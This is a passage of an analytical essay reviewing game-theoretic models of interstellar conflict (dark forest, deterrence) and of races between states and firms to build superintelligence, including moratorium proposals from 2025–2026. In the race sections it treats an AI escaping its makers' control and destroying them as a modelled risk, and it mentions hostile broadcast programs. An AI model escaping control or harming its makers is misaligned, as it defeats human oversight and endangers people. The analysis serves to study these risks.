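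The answer changes if striking Earth could lead to the neighbour's own destruction. Suppose that the neighbour loses 1 if somebody destroys it and nothing otherwise. Let *h* be the chance that Earth would attack if left alone, and *r* the chance that striking Earth would lead to the neighbour's destruction. Waiting is worth −*h* and striking −*r*, so the neighbour should strike only if *h* is greater than *r*. Naudé mentions that a strike might give away the attacker's position, but neither game includes this risk. Chao Yu, whose 2015 article is Naudé's source for the two premises, took the risk more seriously and concluded that the safest response to finding another civilisation is to reduce contact with the outside, rather than to observe or eliminate the civilisation.

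### A trap of mutual fear

Two civilisations that both want peace might still fight because each fears that the other will attack. *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) calls this a Hobbesian trap.

Suppose each side gets 0 if neither strikes. A side that strikes while the other holds back loses 2, a side that holds back while the other strikes loses 10, and if both strike, each loses 6. If the other side strikes with probability *q*, holding back has an expected payoff of −10*q* and striking has one of −2 − 4*q*, so striking is better whenever *q* is above one third. If each side were sure the other would hold back, both would hold back. But a side that thinks the other equally likely to strike or hold back should strike. Because the game is symmetrical, this makes striking the risk-dominant choice.

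Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis doubt that messages could reduce the fear. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how people use them in context. Someone learning an unknown language has to interact with its speakers and see what they are responding to, which civilisations exchanging signals over light-years cannot do. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that even spreading knowledge of another civilisation's location would be dangerous.

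Baum and colleagues, whom Naudé cites, are more hopeful about language in *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011). They suggest that two civilisations could start from physical facts known to both, such as the properties of hydrogen. That might be enough for exchanging science, but it wouldn't establish trust, because either side could still lie.

Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding a neighbouring civilisation would be reassuring, because it would suggest that there are many others. If we first thought our galaxy equally likely to hold ten civilisations or 100,000, finding one within 100 light-years would make the larger number about 10,000 times as likely as the smaller. If so many civilisations exist and haven't destroyed each other, something may be stopping them from attacking. Each side could then expect the other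 to hold back, so neither would need to attack first out of fear.

Jebari and Asker leave open what that something is, but it affects how safe a newly discovered civilisation would be. The civilisation is fairly safe if interstellar attack is impractical or if others punish aggressors, but not if the others have survived only by hiding. Large numbers may not prevent an attack either. In a game by Navarro and Pereau (2026), many civilisations discover a planet that all of them want destroyed, and each would prefer that another did it. As their number grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the attacker's cost and *v* is the value of the planet's destruction to each of them. If the cost is a tenth of the value, the chance approaches 90 per cent. But the game assumes that the attack is anonymous, so it leaves out punishment.

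The long survival of life on Earth is weak evidence that other civilisations show restraint, or that the galaxy has no others. Vidal, Fields and colleagues calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since Earth formed. An old civilisation that wanted no rivals could have wiped out life here long before humans evolved. The evidence is weak because nobody would be here to consider it if one had.

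### Dam's result about unseen parties

Many models of the decision to strike leave out unseen witnesses. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, the computer scientist Harvey Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments and found that ten assume a known set of players. In one of the ten, by Kuusela and Roy (2024), a strong civilisation may attack a growing one when it expects to be overtaken and doesn't know the other's intentions. But every civilisation in their model knows where the others are, and attacks arrive instantly. The other six treatments all consider unseen parties, three in a game or simulation and three only in words. Dam didn't choose the sixteen by a fixed rule, so the count is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

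In his own model, a civilisation has found a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Time passes in steps, each long enough for a nearby party to respond. The civilisation wants to survive for as many steps as possible. Parties that the civilisation hasn't detected may attack it, help it or destroy the neighbour, and their behaviour may depend on what the civilisation does.

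Suppose that one choice is better than another as long as no unseen party acts. Dam proves that it remains the better bet, whatever else the civilisation believes, only while the probability that an unseen party acts is at most

*m* / (*m* + *a*(*n* − 1)).

Here,

- *n* is the number of steps after the first, which must be at least two;
- *a* is the chance that the civilisation survives a step in which nobody attacks it;
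- *m* is how many more steps it can expect to survive with the favoured choice than with the alternative, if no unseen party acts.

The remaining term, *a*(*n* − 1), is the most that unseen parties could add to the alternative's advantage. Both choices give the same expected survival, 1 + *a* steps, before any response can take effect. In the worst case, the favoured choice then brings almost certain destruction, while the alternative attracts a protector who keeps the civilisation alive for nearly all the remaining *n* − 1 steps. Let *w* be the probability that an unseen party acts. The favoured choice is certain to be the better bet if (1 − *w*)*m* is at least *w* × *a*(*n* − 1), which rearranges to the formula above.

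Dam's main example is a neighbour that is certain to attack in every step after the first. The civilisation has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step without an attack. Each attack by the neighbour destroys it with a probability of 99 per cent, and each of its own strikes destroys the neighbour with a probability of 90 per cent. With two later steps, it can expect to survive for

- 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.01 ≈ 1.91 steps if it does neither;
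- 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.901 ≈ 2.63 steps if it strikes.

The 0.901 is the chance that the strike works, plus the small chance that both the strike and the neighbour's attack fail. So *m* is about 0.722, and the threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445. Over longer periods it falls:

| Later steps, *n* | Advantage of striking, *m* | *a*(*n* − 1) | Highest safe probability that an unseen party acts |
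|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 7.29 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

The civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of dying in each step even without an attack, so it seldom lasts long and the advantage of striking levels off early. The imagined protector could remove that danger for every remaining step. If unseen parties never help, the three thresholds are 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474. If help can raise the chance of surviving a step to at most 95 per cent, the threshold over two hundred steps is about 0.30 instead of 0.039.

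Distance also raises the threshold. Over six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if the nearest unseen party needs one step to respond, and 0.768 if it needs five. But the civilisation can't be certain that nobody is closer.

The result rules out a universal argument for striking first that ignores witnesses, but it doesn't show that striking is wrong. Above the threshold, only some beliefs about unseen parties reverse the ranking. A civilisation that was certain witnesses existed, but thought they would attack it whatever it did, might still do best to strike. The same threshold applies when collaborating or doing nothing is the favoured choice, and for all three choices it is below one half if a nearby party could respond in the next step. The result doesn't apply to a civilisation that knows every choice but one would destroy it.

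Dam also doesn't estimate how likely unseen parties are to exist, or explain why they would help. The calculation covers only how long the civilisation survives, so it would have to change for one that wanted territory or cared about its neighbour. One strange possibility is that a strike attracts a weak attacker, and a strong attacker then goes elsewhere because it no longer expects to find its target alive. In one of his examples, this raises expected survival from 1.97 to 4.87 steps, out of seven.

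### What an attacker would have to get right

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, uses ideas from the Cold War to estimate the risk of punishment more directly. To go unpunished, an attacker must identify every important target, hit them all hard enough and permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. There must also be no other civilisation that is able and willing to respond. If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each of these four things, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. If it is 90 per cent sure, the chance is about 34 per cent.

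If punishment means destruction, these figures are values of *r* in the corrected game above. The neighbour should then strike only if it thinks the chance that Earth would attack is above 18.5 or 34 per cent, depending on which figure is used. But Korhonen chose the inputs for illustration, and an attacker that was 99.9 per cent sure of each condition would run a risk of only 0.4 per cent.

Nobody could easily become that sure. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attacker would see its target as it was 200 years earlier, and its weapons would need at least another 200 years to arrive. In those 400 years, the target might develop new weapons or found colonies. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be nearly 900 years.

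An attacker could also misjudge a civilisation's strength from its appearance. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees sailing boats off a modern beach resort and concludes that his war galleon is safe. An advanced civilisation might imitate a primitive one to lure attackers into revealing themselves. An attacker could learn to judge unfamiliar civilisations reliably only by fighting several of them and surviving its mistakes.

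A few survivors could undo an attacker's victory. Korhonen says that 5,000 people, growing in number by 1 per cent a year, would become seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short for an attacker that wants permanent safety.

Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, expects cooperative civilisations to dominate the galaxy because they can defend one another, which would make dark forest attackers rare. He cites Korhonen in support, but Korhonen thinks allies would probably be too far away to help fight off a surprise attack. They could still punish the attacker later, but this would deter only attackers that expected retaliation.

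### Whether building superintelligence would provoke an attack

The premises of the dark forest argument can be used to argue both for and against building a superintelligence. If others may attack without warning, a civilisation might want a superintelligence for defence. But if others attack because they fear a sudden leap in power, staying small and avoiding that leap might be safer.

Even a well-meaning civilisation might attack. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* describes aliens who want as many civilisations as possible to flourish. They might destroy one whose rapid growth seemed to threaten the rest, most likely early in its expansion, because it would become harder to destroy as it grew. Humanity may already look like such a threat, because greenhouse gases are changing the light that reaches other stars from Earth.

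However, those signs come from growth, not AI. Astronomers on another planet might be unable to detect a superintelligence running in ordinary data centres. A civilisation that abstained from building superintelligence but surrounded its star with solar collectors would be much easier to see.

The delay also makes it less likely that building superintelligence would provoke an attack. If observers 200 light-years away noticed a superintelligence on Earth, their weapons couldn't arrive until at least 400 years after it was built. If the superintelligence reached technological maturity within a century, the weapons would be at least 300 years too late. An attacker that understood this would have to strike at the first signs of technology, or even of life. It couldn't yet know whether the inhabitants would build superintelligence, so abstaining would offer them little protection from such an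 attack.

Giving up superintelligence might help more against an attacker that already had probes in the solar system. The probes could watch laboratories on Earth and act within hours, so they might spare a civilisation that had clearly given up superintelligence and destroy one that was about to build it. But nobody has found any such probes, and a civilisation able to place them here could have attacked long ago.

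Very advanced civilisations might have more to fear from newcomers than their technology suggests. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider travellers who live on ships so fast that time aboard passes 10,000 times more slowly than on a planet. They could cross the galaxy within a lifetime, but hitting a 100-kilogram object would release roughly as much energy as the Chicxulub asteroid impact 66 million years ago. For travellers approaching Earth, the 12,000 years between hunter-gatherers and the first interstellar probes would seem to last about a year. They would therefore have reason to hide, or to send machines ahead to destroy possible enemies. Civilisations that stayed on planets or travelled more slowly wouldn't have these weaknesses.

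The physicist Adrian Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggests that conspicuous civilisations may be rare because others have destroyed many of them. But he notes that attacking also makes a civilisation conspicuous. When a noisy planet suddenly falls silent, observers may infer that somebody has taken it and search nearby for the attacker. If that danger deterred every attacker, noisy civilisations would survive. So Kent expects at most a mixture of more and less cautious species, in which being conspicuous is dangerous but not always fatal. Even a species that preferred to hide might destroy a noisy neighbour before that neighbour attracted a more dangerous one.

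Kent therefore thinks humanity should consider living almost indefinitely on the resources of the solar system. A civilisation could do this with or without superintelligence. A commenter in the online discussion *dark forest theories* doubts that people would stick to this. Humans have already sent out probes and radio signals hoping aliens will find them, and a growing civilisation will probably build something visible eventually.

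Whether a civilisation should build a superintelligence for defence also depends on alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation without one has a 1 per cent chance of being attacked and a 10 per cent chance of surviving an attack. Building one raises the chance of being attacked to 3 per cent and the chance of surviving an attack to 80 per cent. The risk that attackers destroy the civilisation then falls from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, so building is safer only if the chance that the superintelligence destroys its makers is below about 0.3 per cent.

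### Defence without superintelligence

An abstaining civilisation would struggle to defend a planet. According to Korhonen, a one-tonne object travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, so two such objects would carry roughly as much as all the world's nuclear weapons. A telescope as sensitive as Hubble might detect a large probe approaching at 12 per cent of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

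Retaliation is more promising than a shield, because the defender only has to keep enough weapons to do unacceptable damage. An attacker that wants to escape punishment has to destroy nearly everything. Korhonen cites an estimate that the ability to destroy any ten cities would be enough for nuclear deterrence between the United States and Russia. Between stars, the defender wouldn't need to keep its forces on constant alert, because the weapons would take decades or centuries to arrive. It could hide habitats far from its sun and build the weapons after an attack, and none of this obviously requires superintelligence.

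The same preparations could frighten other civilisations, because a ship that can reach another star quickly is also a weapon that can destroy a planet there. Korhonen thinks civilisations confined to one star system might feel most threatened, since they have the least chance of surviving a strike. A civilisation that abstains from superintelligence would be harder to destroy if its people were scattered across many habitats, but its ban would also be harder to enforce.

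Deterrence would probably fail against an attacker that could find and destroy every hidden habitat, or strike without revealing where it came from. Korhonen assumes that technology eventually stops making civilisations much less vulnerable, so even the most advanced attacker has something to fear. If a superintelligence could overcome that limit, an abstaining civilisation could do little to deter it. Abstaining might also make a civilisation easier to attack, because its technology would probably change less while the weapons were on their way. But an attacker could exploit this only if it knew the civilisation was abstaining.

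Some attacks might be possible without sending weapons. Naudé mentions that an alien AI could broadcast a harmful program, or instructions for a disguised bomb, and rely on the recipients to use them. A civilisation could protect itself by refusing to run or build anything it received, but every laboratory with a radio telescope would have to follow this rule.

An expanding civilisation might not want to attack. Korhonen argues that starfaring settlers may find asteroids and gas giants more useful than an inhabited planet, and that even a one-sided trade could be worth more to them than a war. Any threat of retaliation would give them another reason to leave the inhabitants alone. An abstaining civilisation might then keep its planet but little else.

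## What rivalry between states shows about holding back

Nobody has seen one civilisation deter another, but states have often had to decide whether to forgo something their rivals might adopt. Their record can show whether competitors ever hold back, and what makes that easier. It can't settle what would happen between civilisations around different stars, because states share a planet.

### A race that trades safety for speed

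*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

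A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's ability, even its own. If all *n* teams take the same precautions, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

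*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/*en*

If µ is at least *en*, they take full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/*en*. With µ = 1, the formulas for this and two other cases give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
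| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team has more reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. A larger µ makes the race safer because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins.

The model assumes that some team will build superintelligence, so we can't use it to judge whether anyone would refuse to build it. It does show how rivalry could make superintelligence more dangerous.

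### How fear of losing control changes the game

A 2026 post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, adds the option of not building. If neither of two sides builds, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds alone wins, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI has a probability *p* of escaping control and destroying both sides.

Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing −10 and destruction −90. If both sides think *p* is 5 per cent, they expect these payoffs, with A's first in each cell:

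| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| A builds | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A does better by building whatever B does, and so does B. Both therefore build and end up with −4.5, although they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they think *p* is 20 per cent, the payoffs change:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
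| A builds | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to build only if B builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they expect the others to desert.

The game changes at the point where building alone is worth exactly as much as nobody building. If winning is worth *W* and destruction costs *D*, that happens when

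*p* = *W*/(*W* + *D*),

which is 10 per cent here. It would be 50 per cent if destruction were only as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it were 99 times as bad.

The formula doesn't include how much a side would hate to lose, but this affects how much trust is needed. With *p* at 20 per cent, A should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that B will. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, A would have to be about 71 per cent sure.

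Holding back also requires both sides to be afraid, because one confident government is enough to start a race that the other considers disastrous. If A thinks *p* is 20 per cent and B thinks it is 5 per cent, B will build regardless of what A does. A can foresee this, and it builds too because it expects −18 if it builds and −26 if it holds back.

### Which game states are in

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find a similar switch when two countries choose between developing AI cautiously and hurrying. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second 2, and a cautious country has a 25 per cent chance of beating one that hurries. Hurrying alone then raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 75 per cent, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If each country's loss from the shared danger of hurrying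 is less than 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is greater than 2, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual hurrying.

When the countries choose again in every round, caution gets harder to sustain as human-level AI comes closer. Suppose the harm from the danger is 1, which leaves hurrying with a net advantage of 1 in the round when human-level AI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent per round, mutual caution survives as long as it yields about 0.11 more than hurrying alone in each round before then. At 50 per cent, it has to yield 1 more.

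*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this measure leaves out the chance that the AI destroys its makers, and including that chance would turn the dilemma into a stag hunt.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing imply a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would overwhelm every other military, including nuclear forces. But then rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, whoever controlled the superintelligence could overthrow their own government, and if it escaped control it could defeat its makers. These dangers give each state a reason to hold back if the others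 do.

However, a state can accept all this and still build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building one from 20 per cent to 5 would reverse the decision.

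Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be before two states would pause. They set the value of a safe victory at 1 and assume that a state that races to victory has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. For two equally capable states, with little technological uncertainty and everything going to the winner, their formulas give three ranges for the cost of losing control:

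- below about 1.6, both race;
- between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause;
- above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If the advantage from winning were 30 per cent smaller, the boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is far ahead, it may pause out of caution while the other races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that it is growing as people worry more about losing control.

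In other recent work, too, cooperation depends on the size of the shared danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could make cooperation possible. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual safety has the higher expected total payoff once the accumulated risk can exceed about 13 per cent. The unsafe choice is still tempting because it always earns more within a round, and falling behind made players in the experiment more likely to choose it.

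In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Both face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. Racing is the only stable outcome if this risk is low, and keeping pace with safety research is the only stable outcome if it is high. At levels in between, either can be stable. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year in an all-out race and 5 per cent if both firms kept pace with safety research. Both firms would then be better off keeping pace if racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year.

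Each firm might still gain by breaking away, but the threat that its rival will then race too can deter it. The threat deters less well if firms can hide their progress, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't react to what they learn.

Much of this literature is about going slower rather than abstaining. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the countries will succeed. The states in Roussel and colleagues' model can win the race while "pausing", and the firms that keep pace continue to advance as fast as safety allows. These models support the idea that rivals could agree to delay superintelligence, but they give much less reason to think that rivals could agree never to build it.

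### Guns, clones and germs

In 1979 Noel Perrin, a professor of English, argued that Japan stopped using guns for more than 200 years after 1637 and went back to the sword. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians reject this. An order of 1588 told villagers to surrender their weapons, including guns, but in practice the authorities mostly cared about who could carry swords. In the domain of Matsumoto in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. In one mountain district, 955 households owned 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836.

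The government may still have held back the technology. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues that the Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, deliberately ended the manufacture and improvement of firearms. Counts of guns in villages don't refute this. But the shogunate had already defeated its domestic rivals and kept most foreigners out, so even if Astroth is right, Japan is an example of restraint without serious competitors. The policy became untenable when American warships arrived in the 1850s.

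Human cloning is a clearer case of restraint. In 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments then banned cloning babies, and almost thirty years later there is no confirmed case of a cloned baby. Aguirre lists the bioengineering of humans among the things people have chosen to limit. But a country that cloned babies would gain no power over its neighbours, so Dafoe's mechanism, in which groups have to copy whatever strengthens their rivals, doesn't apply.

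Biological weapons are a harder test because they could have military value. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a convention banned them in 1972 without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. The United States kept to its decision throughout, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state that gave up superintelligence could rely on the same protection only if a rival's superintelligence couldn't disable its nuclear forces.

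### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. About a month before the call, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence and invest more than $53 billion. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

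In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and states deliberately establish "mutually assured compute destruction". Under such proposals, each side could sabotage or destroy the other's data centres if the other broke the agreement.

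Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction when they announced it. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if the two governments don't act. According to Axios' *First look*, they think people can slow its development but can't prevent it. They also recognise that governments may not listen.

AI company leaders became more favourable to delay during 2026. Early in the year, Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* criticised Amodei for insisting that developers had to push forward, and argued that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Amodei called for slowing AI development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and more than 1,300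 computer scientists urged the American government to help develop tools for an international slowdown. The leaders' commitments, assessed by experts in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), were voluntary. Little detail was published about the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November.

A developer can also delay without an agreement. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's equilibria, the leading firm pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research, because it would lose more from an accident than it would gain by extending its lead. It waits until either safety or its rival catches up, so the size of its lead limits how long it can pause. If the rival catches up while both are still far beyond what is safe, the two may race again.

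*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists reasons to expect rivalry to break agreements between states. No world authority can enforce them. States can copy software and train models in secret, and they may not recognise a dangerous capability until somebody has developed it. Each state also gains the most by cheating when the others comply. Leaders may treat falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and a disaster with AI as a distant possibility. To win elections, a government may also choose a short-term lead over a long-term agreement.

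*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks escape is impossible because "winner takes all, and there is no pause button". A state that discovers a rival's superintelligence too late can't retaliate by building its own.

Katzke and Futerman accept that control of AI in general would probably fail, because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and inspectors would learn too many secrets. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence alone. At present, building superintelligence would require the largest data centres, which states could keep separate from their military systems. Inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. In their example payoff table, each state does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in nine. But they concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would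 make a secret project harder to find.

A delay of some years therefore seems possible if both governments come to fear losing control and can detect a large project, but neither condition is assured. The threat to destroy data centres might preserve an agreement, but it might also start the war that Katzke and Futerman fear. A permanent agreement would also have the enforcement problems of any permanent ban.

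### Rivals that cannot watch each other

Civilisations far apart in space couldn't make the agreements that states might, because news of a broken promise would arrive so late. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, there would be an enormous delay in seeing a rival's progress, so the threat of racing in return would deter almost nobody. The threat of sabotage would be useless too, because a superintelligence would have had centuries or millennia to prepare by the time its rivals learned of it.

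Each civilisation would have to guess what the others are like. With the payoffs in the stag-hunt table, it needs to be at least 44 per cent sure that nobody else will build in order to hold back itself. If it has a thousand rivals that decide independently, each must have about a 99.9 per cent chance of holding back. It is hard to imagine what could justify that much confidence in unknown species.

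However, the table only includes building and not building, and leaves out delay. States have to choose quickly because a few months' lead might be decisive. But civilisations hundreds of millions of light-years apart could wait a thousand years without trusting anyone and lose almost nothing, as the earlier calculation of frontiers showed.

Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the same conclusion. Suppose that cutting all precautions would save a civilisation 1,000 years, and that civilisations become able to build superintelligence at random times spread over a billion years. The ratio of these two periods, µ in the model, is a million. If no civilisation knows how early or late it is compared with the others, each takes full precautions unless there are more than a million competitors, even if all of them consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The model exaggerates the incentive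 to hurry because it assumes that whoever finishes first gets everything, whereas distant civilisations could each keep the territory they had reached.

A civilisation that abstains for ever gets no such reassurance, because a rival that arrives in a billion years can still overpower it. Distance from aliens also doesn't slow a race at home. If a civilisation's own states are months apart in their progress towards superintelligence, they need inspections and credible threats as much as they would if there were no aliens.
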